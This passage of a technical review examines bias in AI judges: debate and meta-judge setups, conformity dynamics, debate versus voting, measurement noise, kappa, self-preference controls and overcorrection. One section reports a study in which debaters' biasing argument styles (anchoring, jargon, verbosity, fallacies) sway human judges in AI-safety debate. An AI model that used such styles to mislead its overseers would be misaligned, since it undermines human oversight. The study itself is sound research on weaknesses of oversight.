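| Reasoning first | 0.831 | 11.1 | 10.8 |
| Order swapped | 0.781 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| One response lengthened | 0.741 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| False majority | 0.732 | 4.4 | 7.6 |

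If the flips were random, three of the four falls would be close to the size observed, and the fourth would be larger than observed. The falls alone are therefore not evidence of amplified bias. This doesn't prove that the flips were random, since several mixtures of bias and instability could produce the same rates. The largest fall came from asking the models to reason first, which doesn't favour either response and is hardly a shortcut.

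The difference between critics is also evidence against the idea that a critic passes on its own bias. Llama and DeepSeek-V3 were almost equally consistent on MT-Bench when they judged alone, at 0.814 and 0.821. But when they critiqued R1-Qwen-32B, Llama lowered its consistency by 1.8 points and DeepSeek-V3 lowered it by 17.8. DeepSeek-V3 may have disagreed more often or argued more persuasively.

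Three controls would help to separate the explanations:

- **A harmless change.** Researchers could reword the instructions without adding a cue and run the debate again. If consistency falls just as far, the debate is unstable. Rerunning the identical prompt would be a weaker check, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.01, where output hardly varies.
- **The direction of the changes.** If debate strengthens verbosity bias, more verdicts should go to the longer response after the debate than before it. On the preference data, the lengthened response was always the one people had rejected, so researchers could also count how many correct verdicts became wrong.
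- **A critic that is free to agree.** Elasky and colleagues used such a critic in their experiments on programs and puzzles. With the same models and pairs, it would show how much of the fall comes from the instruction to disagree.

### Meta-judges and a critic without position bias

Ma and colleagues also tested meta-judges on the same pairs. Two to four models judged each pair without seeing one another's verdicts. A meta-judge then either chose one of these verdicts or read them all and wrote its own. The researchers shuffled the verdicts so their order would not favour any model.

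Consistency was only 1.4 points lower on average than with a single judge. After a change of order, there was no measurable loss. GPT-4o-mini's rate on the preference data rose from 0.793 to 0.854 when it based its verdict on those of all four models. Meta-judges with only two verdicts lost about two points, while those with three or four did about as well as a single judge.

The false majority caused the largest average loss, 2.6 points. Every judge in the pool had read the same false claim, so the meta-judge had no verdict from a model that hadn't seen it. Working independently keeps judges from influencing one another, but a cue in their shared prompt can still mislead them all.

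Meta-judges therefore look safer than debate, but only debate required one of the models to object. The comparison doesn't show whether debate did worse because of that requirement or because the models talked to each other.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the critic with one that had no position bias. They made it by applying a method called PINE to Qwen1.5-32B, an older open model. A language model normally processes text from left to right, so it can take the first response into account while processing the second, but not the reverse. PINE lets the model take each response into account while processing the other, and arranges them by their estimated importance, so their order in the prompt doesn't affect the result. It needs no extra training, but it does need access to the model's internals.

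| Judge | Pairs | No debate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | MT-Bench | 0.793 | 0.817 | 0.825 | 0.831 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | MT-Bench | 0.814 | 0.802 | 0.812 | 0.821 |
| GPT-4o-mini | User preferences | 0.793 | 0.786 | 0.804 | 0.815 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | User preferences | 0.823 | 0.781 | 0.786 | 0.788 |

Ma and colleagues emphasise that consistency rose from round to round, but only GPT-4o-mini clearly gained compared with no debate. Llama gained about three pairs in 480 on MT-Bench and lost 3.5 points on the preference data.

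The PINE critic avoided the large drops that ordinary critics caused, such as GPT-4o-mini's fall to 0.648 on MT-Bench with a copy of itself as critic. But the PINE critic was also a different and weaker model, which may have been less able to change the judge's verdict. Testing an unaltered Qwen1.5-32B as critic would show how much of the benefit comes from PINE. A critic that ignores order should also raise consistency whether or not it is right, because it tends to push the judge towards the same response in both debates.

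Adding the PINE model to a meta-judge's pool made little difference. Meta-judges that had to select a verdict chose PINE's less often than chance. The researchers suggest that the meta-judges preferred verdicts with more compelling explanations. If so, an unbiased verdict does little to help a meta-judge unless it is also well argued.

### How judges come to agree

Judges in a debate may adopt a peer's answer for reasons unrelated to the peer's arguments. The peer may sound confident, several peers may give the same answer, or the answer may come from a source the judge favours. Researchers call this conformity, and it can turn a slight preference in each judge into a unanimous verdict.

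Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, observed debate spreading self-preference among judges. Six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 compared answers written by those two models, read one another's verdicts and judged again, for seven rounds in total. At low temperatures, the group settled on its own model's answers within one or two rounds, and its agreement with human verdicts fell. At temperatures of 0.8 and above, the initial preference was less likely to spread through the group. Both models are long out of date, so the result is more useful as an illustration of the process than as an estimate for current judges.

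To explain the process, Okawa borrows a model from physics that describes how magnets align. In its simplest form, it is:

m(t+1) = tanh[(J · m(t) + h) / T]

m(t) is the group's average opinion in round t, from −1 (everyone chooses one answer) to +1 (everyone chooses the other). J is how strongly agents follow the group, h is the preference each agent has by itself, and T is the amount of randomness. When J is larger than T, even a tiny preference can spread through the whole group.

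Suppose that J = 1 and h = 0.1, and that the group starts without an opinion. With T = 0.5, the first round gives m = tanh(0.2) = 0.20, which means 60% of the agents choose the favoured answer. That share rises to 77%, 93% and 98% over the next three rounds. With T = 2, it starts at 52.5% and never exceeds 55%. Each agent's own preference is the same in both cases. (T in the formula is not on the same scale as a language model's temperature setting.)

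Okawa also tested the model on choices that gave agents nothing to argue about. Agents chose between the symbols O and I after seeing only a list of the others' choices, and Okawa made one symbol slightly more likely initially. At low temperatures, the agents converged on that symbol, so agreement can spread even when agents exchange no reasons. In a separate task on gender stereotypes, DeepSeek-V3 followed the group most strongly, while the GPT-4.1 models showed little sign of following it.

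The evidence on confidence and sycophancy is less clear. Okawa showed agents how confident their peers were and, in another test, prompted agents to be more sycophantic. The paper gives inconsistent descriptions of the effect of showing confidence. It also describes all its changes as reducing consensus, including the sycophantic prompt, which should have increased it.

Mixing different agents seems to help. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3 reached a weaker consensus on the symbols than groups of a single model. In the MT-Bench experiment, agents with different temperatures showed less self-preference and agreed with people more often than agents with the same temperature. But the benefit depends on how the agents differ, because models from different companies can share a preference, as most of Soumik's judges did for markdown.

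Raising the temperature has a drawback too, because it makes single verdicts less repeatable. The added randomness makes it harder for a shared preference to take over, but it doesn't give any judge a better reason for its verdict.

### Debate compared with a vote

If judges mostly move towards what the others already think, a developer could skip the discussion and count their first verdicts. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks. Five copies of a model answered each question separately, and the vote took the most common answer. In the debates, the copies went on to discuss their answers for two, three or five rounds. The debates had three formats: every agent saw all the other answers, each agent saw only a few, or a central agent combined them.

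| Model | One agent | Best debate format | Vote on first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.721 | 0.738 | 0.769 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.620 | 0.699 | 0.724 |

Voting had higher average accuracy than debate for both models, but Qwen's result depends on a single benchmark. On simple arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time, and the best debate format in the table was right only 76% of the time. Without arithmetic, Qwen's averages are 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for the debate. For Llama, the vote stays about two points ahead.

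Only one of the benchmarks resembles the work of an AI judge. It asks the model which of two responses people preferred, so guessing gives 50%. Qwen scored 48.7% with a vote and between 46.7% and 50.7% with debate. Llama scored 49.7% with a vote and between 44.3% and 54.0% with debate. Both models scored close to chance with either method, so this benchmark is a poor test of whether debate improves judgment.

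Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why debate adds so little. In their model, an agent has a weight for each possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself. Its belief in the right answer becomes:

p_new = (w + c) / (W + n)

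Here w is the agent's weight for the right answer, W is the total of its weights, c is the number of agents that gave the right answer, and n is the number of agents.

Take five agents that each start with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each is right with probability 3/5, or 0.6:

- If three of the five give the right answer, each agent's new belief is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 0.6, the same as before.
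- If four do, it rises to 0.7, and the next round is more likely to go well.
- If only two do, it falls to 0.5, and the next round is more likely to go badly.

On average, three of the five are right, so the expected belief remains 0.6, as it does in every later round. Such a process is called a martingale. Debate may lead one group to the right answer and another to the wrong one, but on average it doesn't bring the agents closer to the truth.

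A vote does improve the result. The probability that at least three of the five first answers are right is 68%, compared with 60% for one agent. If the agents debate for one round before voting, the figure drops slightly to 67%, because they have all been influenced by the same first answers and are no longer independent.

Voting cancels out random mistakes but magnifies the effect of a shortcut that most of the judges share. Suppose the wrong answer is longer, and a shared preference for length leaves each agent with only a 40% chance of being right. By the same calculation, the majority is then right just 32% of the time. Choi and colleagues exclude this case from their analysis of voting by assuming that each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other.

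Their argument about debate rests on other assumptions, namely that the agents have the same average belief and that every answer counts equally, however good or bad the reasons for it. Supporters of debate would reject the second assumption, because they expect a sound objection to carry more weight than a poor one. Hu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by assuming that agents can pass a correct interpretation of the task to one another. Which proof applies to AI judges depends on whether the judges respond to the quality of an argument, which neither proof establishes.

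The experiments offer some support for the martingale, since the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round. Choi and colleagues also gave right answers an advantage by preventing agents from changing an answer once it was right, which requires the answer key. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic questions was 68%, compared with 50% in an ordinary debate.

Under one rule that didn't use the key, agents were told to keep any answer that matched the majority. Under another, they were told to adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. Both rules improved on ordinary debate but left Qwen's average at about 0.76, no better than a plain vote. If most agents shared a shortcut, both rules would also entrench it, because the majority answer would be the biased one.

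In one test where Qwen agents played a doctor, a psychologist and other specialists, debate scored higher than voting on medical questions, 84.2% to 82.4%. The roles did not help on school mathematics, where voting scored 93.7% and the best debate 89.0%.

### Panels and ChatEval on harder pairs

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested group judging on 650 questions with six answers each. Judges compared every pair of answers in both orders. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they were much closer in quality.

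A panel combined the verdicts of three different models without any discussion between them. For debate, the researchers used ChatEval, in which copies of one model discuss the answers in different roles. They report the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts, which the table converts to consistency rates. The first figure in each cell is for the panel's best member or for the ChatEval model without debate.

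| Method | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of three stronger models | 0.928 → 0.933 | 0.750 → 0.755 |
| Panel of three weaker models | 0.867 → 0.884 | 0.585 → 0.600 |
| ChatEval with Qwen3-4B | 0.871 → 0.666 | 0.614 → 0.349 |
| ChatEval with Qwen3-30B | 0.820 → 0.739 | 0.351 → 0.482 |

The panels were slightly more consistent than their best members, while ChatEval was less consistent in three of four cases. The fourth case is doubtful because in the paper's main results, Qwen3-30B alone has a consistency rate of 0.587, not 0.351, on the hard pairs. Compared with 0.587, debate made it less consistent too.

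Feng and colleagues then reduced the number of rounds, changed one of the roles and had the judges speak simultaneously. Every version did worse than no debate. This agrees with the result from Ma and colleagues, who used older models and a single critic whose job was to contradict the judge. However, one of the ChatEval roles was also a critic, and these consistency rates mix position bias with random variation.

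If the group had picked between the two answers at random, its verdicts would match half the time, so 0.349 for Qwen3-4B is too low for random verdicts. Either the order of the answers had a systematic effect, or the group often called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. Counting the ties and the wins for the first answer would show which.

Comparing the panels with ChatEval puts debate at some disadvantage, because the panels combined different models and ChatEval used only one. To isolate the effect of discussion, researchers would have to let the panel members talk to each other, then compare their verdicts before and after.

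A simpler change helped more than either panel did on hard pairs. Feng and colleagues had a judge write its criteria once for each question and use them for every pair of answers. This reduced the share of inconsistent pairs by 16.1%. It also reduced by 11.0% the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a ranking without contradictions. On the hard set, the stronger panel had reduced these measures by 2% and 4%, and the weaker panel by 4% and 2%.

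The researchers explain the gain in terms of "situational preference", a judge's habit of applying different standards to different pairs. Debate can make this worse if each new speaker brings up another standard. Writing the criteria first has its own risk, because a judge that lists "thoroughness" as a criterion may reward padding every time.

### Whether a biasing style can win an advocate debate

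Advocate debate has a different weakness, because the debaters choose what the judge reads. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater can gain an advantage from its style of argument in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a Brown University study. The judges were people, as in the original proposal for debate.

The researchers used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side described the case, made its argument and gave a rebuttal, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four styles, which they call anchoring, fallacy oversight, pro-jargon and verbosity. They applied each style to the correct side in some debates and the incorrect side in others, to separate the style's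 effect from the strength of the case. This produced 64 altered debates from the four originals.

Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit. The biasing styles shifted choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In a debate that would otherwise split people evenly, about 59% would choose that side. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The study found no evidence that one style worked better than another.

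The researchers had screened the altered debates with six AI judges. They kept a debate only if the style moved at least one judge towards the side that used it and moved none away, and they rewrote the debates that failed. The study therefore can't show how often such styles sway AI judges. The screening may also have made the effect on people larger than it would be in a random sample of debates.

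Liu and colleagues conclude that style can influence a verdict even when the other side can respond, but their design doesn't fully test this. They rewrote one side's arguments and left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never answered the new version. It couldn't point out a fallacy or complain about padding, as supporters of debate expect a good opponent to do. The experiment shows that people respond to style in a two-sided transcript, but an opponent that could see the altered arguments might reduce the effect.

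Some people resisted the biasing style. The 88 participants who correctly identified the side using it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have helped them discount it, but people who already distrusted one side may also have been more likely to call it biased. Among participants who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Physical evidence may be a better guide, or careful readers may be more likely to mention it.

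People were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% of the time) than when it spoke second (41%). The paper treats this as an effect of speaking order, but that side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the gap may partly reflect which mysteries were easier. Running each story in both orders would separate the two explanations.

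An AI judge may also favour a debater built on the same model as itself, a preference most people wouldn't have. *When AIs Judge AIs* cites earlier work by Liang and colleagues in which a judge consistently favoured such a debater. To measure how style affects AI judges, researchers would need judges from a different model family than the debaters, a set of debates that no AI judge had screened, and opponents that respond to the altered arguments.

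## Whether a better bias score means better judging

Most of the evidence for self-audits, outside audits and debate is a change in one score, usually the consistency rate or accuracy under a cue. Either score can rise without the judge getting better.

A judge that always picks the longer response gives the same verdict when the two responses swap positions, but its accuracy depends on how often the longer response is better. It is right 60% of the time if the longer response is better in 60 of 100 pairs, and never right if a researcher pads the worse response in every pair until it is the longer of the two.

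Consistency tests also use only changes that shouldn't affect the verdict, so they can't detect a judge that ignores changes in quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of scoring rubrics, tested for this fault. Mistral-7B wrote two replies to the same conversation, one that met a rubric and one that broke it, and Qwen2.5-7B judged each reply separately. In 493 cases, Qwen's verdict changed in the right direction 38% of the time, stayed the same in 44% and changed in the wrong direction in 18%. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, so current judges probably do better.

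### How often verdicts change by chance

A judge may give different verdicts on the same prompt. If each run independently departs from the judge's usual verdict with probability p and there are no ties, two runs agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p). This is 0.82 at p = 0.10 and about 0.72 at p = 0.17. A researcher who swaps the order of the responses and finds a consistency rate of 0.72 may therefore have measured only this random variation.

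*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured this noise by showing GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.3% and 13.9% of their verdicts, respectively, went against their own majority for that pair. The rate was 2.9% on the 14 easy questions and 23.6% on the 15 hard ones. Applying the formula to each group gives an overall agreement of about 0.79 between two runs. However, the order of the answers varied between runs, which may have caused some of these changes.

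These runs used a temperature of 1, and the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9% at temperature 0. *Pinned and Still Unstable* also found that verdicts changed at temperature 0, at rates ranging from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts, yet its list of the top models was the same in all ten runs. Random changes in opposite directions cancel out in a win rate, but a consistency rate counts every change as a failure.

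Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, remove the noise by sending each original prompt twice. They then calculate the excess:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by repeating the prompt

If adding a cue changes 25% of verdicts and repeating the same prompt without it changes 21%, the cue's excess effect is four points. Lukassen and his coauthors call a result a bias only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above five points. They tested seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Swapping the order of the responses changed the verdicts of all eight decision models but hardly affected the five LLM judges from 2026.

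The data from Norman and colleagues allow a rough version of the same calculation. They report how often a single run matched the majority of a judge's repeated runs, which was 97.9% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 on MT-Bench. Doubling the remaining 2.1% gives an estimate that two runs disagree about 4.2% of the time.

| Judge | Two identical runs disagree (estimate) | Verdict changes after a swap | Difference |
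|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.010 | 0.189 | +0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.122 | +0.110 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.114 | +0.044 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.042 | 0.038 | −0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.056 | 0.041 | −0.015 |

For the two Claude models, swapping the order of the answers changed no more verdicts than repeating the same comparison would. By contrast, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the most repeatable judges in the study but had the strongest position bias, which they showed reliably from one run to the next. Norman and colleagues call this the "consistency–bias paradox".

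The judges were tested with little or no built-in reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a small allowance, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 had reasoning switched off, so the position bias of those two doesn't show that reasoning fails to help.

### What a fair test of a self-audit or debate needs

A fair test first reruns the ordinary prompt on the same pairs to show how many verdicts change without any audit. It also compares each method with an alternative that uses the same number of model calls. A self-audit with three calls should be compared with a majority vote of three ordinary verdicts, and a debate among five judges with a vote that uses as many calls as the debate.

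The researcher must then count both the wrong verdicts that became right and the right verdicts that became wrong. Suppose an audit raises the number of right verdicts from 400 to 420 out of 500. It might have repaired 30 verdicts and broken 10, or repaired 90 and broken 70. If repairs and breaks were equally likely, the net change would have a standard deviation of √40, or 6.3, in the first case and √160, or 12.6, in the second. A gain of 20 is hard to explain by chance in the first case but not in the second.

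The net change in accuracy can even hide nearly all the changes to individual verdicts. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), models labelled pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other. A change in presentation altered 1,524 labels on one dataset. Of these, 701 went from right to wrong and about 699 from wrong to right, so accuracy barely moved. Turning right verdicts into wrong ones matters most for a strong judge, which has few errors to correct, as *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) also points out.

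A judge can also show a net gain by luck, because of the dataset chosen to test it. In *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (2026), an AI judge reviewed labels for the opinions expressed in posts. On one dataset, it corrected 25.5% of the labels and introduced errors in 8.0%. On three others, the corrections and new errors roughly cancelled out. The judge tended to move labels towards "neutral", which happened to suit the first dataset. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) uses the category "lucky deference" for a similar kind of luck, where a judge follows a cue that happens to point to the right answer.

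Nearly all studies compare a correction with the ordinary prompt on the same pairs, and many swap or randomise the order of the responses. Studies of debate often compare it with a vote, as Hu and colleagues and Choi and colleagues did. Repeated runs are rarer, although Ye and colleagues already used them in 2024. Few studies report how many right verdicts a correction changes to wrong ones.

Yin and colleagues discuss broken verdicts only for authority bias. They also didn't rerun the ordinary prompt. In their three self-audits of Claude Opus 4.6 on position bias, which used almost the same prompt, scores ranged from 0.912 to 0.926. Some of the gains they report for other biases are smaller than that 0.014 spread.

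### Cohen's kappa and agreement with people

Agreement with human verdicts seems a safer target than consistency, but it also needs a correction for chance. Cohen's kappa is:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If a judge and a person each prefer the first response in half of 100 pairs and agree on 85, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so κ = (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.70. If a person marks 90 of 100 answers as correct and a lenient judge marks all 100 as correct, they agree on 90%, but p_e is also 0.9, so κ is 0.

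Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from their 21 judges. On MT-Bench, raw agreement with people ranged from 0.79 to 0.85, but kappa only from 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was about 34 to 41 percentage points below its raw agreement, a gap the paper attributes to chance agreement.

The correction for chance explains only about half the gap between the raw agreement of 0.85 and the kappa of 0.49. The other half comes from ties, because raw agreement leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa counts ties as a third label. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one-third, so agreement of 0.85 on all pairs would give a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.49 means that the judge agrees with people on only about 66% of all pairs. Soumik, who counted ties, found a similar raw agreement of 58% to 66% on MT-Bench with the ordinary prompt.

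On MT-Bench, a judge that stops rewarding length may still disagree with people about which pairs deserve a tie. A judge can also agree with people more often just by calling ties at a better rate, even if it keeps all its shortcuts.

A judge's ranking and position bias can also change with the benchmark. On JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, the judges' kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3-70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Response order also affected most judges more on JudgeBench. Swapping the responses changed 7.7% of Llama's verdicts on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench.

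Kappa can mislead in the other direction when one label is much more common than the rest, because it can be low even though the raters rarely disagree. If two people agree on 96 of 100 pairs, and 95 of those 96 are ties, kappa can be as low as 0.31.

### A control group for self-preference

A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one seems to favour itself. But if it got the question wrong, it probably finds the question hard, and it may prefer the wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations with a control group:

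1. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly, or less well than a reference model.
2. They measured the probability that the judge would choose its own answer over the reference answer.
3. They replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also wrong or inferior, and measured the probability again.
4. They subtracted the second probability from the first.

The second comparison is just as hard, but neither answer is the judge's own. If the judge chooses its own wrong answer 50% of the time and another model's wrong answer 45% of the time, only the five-point difference counts as self-preference.

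On a set of mathematics problems, this control reduced the measured self-preference of Qwen2.5-72B from 54.1% to 20.0%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it reduced Llama 3.1-8B's self-preference from 35.5% to 0.3%. GPT-4 had seemed to favour its own inferior summaries of news articles 49.2% of the time, but it chose other models' inferior summaries even more often.

Roytburg and his coauthors attribute 89.6% of the measured effect across 37,448 pairs to general judging errors. That figure appears to be an average over 50 combinations of judge and dataset. In some combinations, the reduction is more than 100% because the judge preferred the other model's wrong answer. Capping those reductions at 100% lowers the average to about 85%, so general judging errors still account for most of the measured effect.

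On MMLU, seven of the eleven judges still favoured themselves by a statistically significant margin, and Llama 3.3-70B did so by 23 points. None of these judges is a current model, so the margins may differ for newer ones.

An earlier study found that judges show less self-preference when they reason step by step before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues tested this against the control group and found that reasoning helped in some cases, but that Qwen models tended to favour themselves more when they reasoned. A remedy that makes a judge better at mathematics will improve the ordinary self-preference score even if the judge favours its own answers as much as before.

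### When a correction goes too far

A judge warned not to favor long answers may start to penalize complete ones. Soumik's two sets of answer pairs, one with padding and one with shortened answers, could be used to check for this. Suppose a judge is right on 30 of 50 padded pairs and on 48 of 50 pairs in which the longer answer is more complete. After a warning, it is right on 45 padded pairs but only 36 of the others. Testing on padded pairs alone would show a gain of 30 percentage points, but across both sets the judge is right on only three more pairs out of 100.

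Judges can also react against a cue they haven't been warned about. Lukassen and colleagues put emotional language on the better answer as well as on the worse one. When the better answer had the emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. A test that put the tone only on the worse answer would have missed this, because a judge that penalizes emotional language reaches the right verdict in that case.

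Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, measured overcorrection directly. Their judges were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, and the cue was the display of sources, such as citation markers and quoted evidence. The pairs were of several kinds:

- **Equal content.** The answers differ only in the display of sources, so the right verdict is a tie.
- **A clear error.** One answer is wrong. The sources accompany the wrong answer in some pairs and the right one in others.
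- **A moderate gap.** Both answers are correct, but the one with sources leaves out a step in the reasoning. Two annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 of 100 such pairs.

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with sources in 85.8% of the pairs of equally good answers built from one set of questions. Claude and DeepSeek chose it about half the time. All three should have called a tie. The researchers then tried instructions ranging from a mild warning about citations to a strict rule that required ties. The stricter instructions stopped the judges from choosing worse answers because they had sources, and accuracy on clear errors stayed at 93% or higher.

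The judges did worse on the moderate pairs, where they began to call ties instead of choosing the better answer. This happened even with some of the less strict instructions. The judges had become less able to tell a good answer from a slightly better one, which tests with only right and wrong answers would not detect. This matters most to developers comparing two strong models, because most of their pairs are close.

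Zhao and colleagues avoided most of this loss by splitting the task into two model calls. The first removed the display of sources but kept the reasoning and any gaps in it, and the second compared the results. The judges then chose the better plain answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases. This supports the view that the test should block the shortcut, although the method relies on a model to remove the sources without hiding a real difference.

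Corrections for length can fail in the same way. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that correcting for length backfires when longer texts really are better. The correction began to do harm at a correlation between length and quality that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60. This threshold was higher for strongly biased judges because they had more bias to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that attempts to remove length bias from reward models, which score responses during training, can lead these models to score short wrong answers above right ones.

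### Planted cues and natural ones

Most of these experiments plant a cue in a pair with a known answer. This makes cause and effect clear, but the cue is often more obvious than anything in ordinary text. Yin and colleagues built their three new sets from factual and mathematical questions, and say researchers still have to check whether the results apply to creative writing and open-ended dialogue.

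*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes why the effect of length on a judge is hard to isolate. Padding an answer may also change its style or fluency. Researchers can avoid that problem by using several natural answers of different lengths, but they can't easily ensure that those answers are equally good.

*JudgeBench* (2024) uses natural answers, pairing a right and a wrong one from the same model. It balances their length, with averages of 562 and 561 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Length therefore gives a judge little help over the whole set, though it can still mislead the judge on individual pairs.

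Natural pairs can also hide a shortcut. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare answers about images. The judges tended to prefer the more informative answer, even when the image showed it was wrong. The more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of the original pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to just above chance.

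Another approach is to count only verdicts that were right before the cue was added, as *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* does to separate bias from ordinary error. But some of those verdicts were lucky guesses, and a second run without the cue would get some of them wrong, so this method also needs repeated runs.

For essays and conversations, researchers could collect natural pairs, ask several people which response is better, and compare the judge's accuracy in two groups. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* uses this measure of length bias:

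LB = accuracy when the longer answer is better − accuracy when the shorter answer is better

Suppose a judge of essays has an accuracy of 0.80 when the longer essay is better and 0.60 when the shorter one is, so its length bias (LB), the difference between the two, is +0.20. After a self-audit, both accuracies are 0.70 and LB is zero. If the longer essay is better in 70% of pairs, the audit has removed the length bias but lowered the judge's overall accuracy from 0.74 to 0.70.
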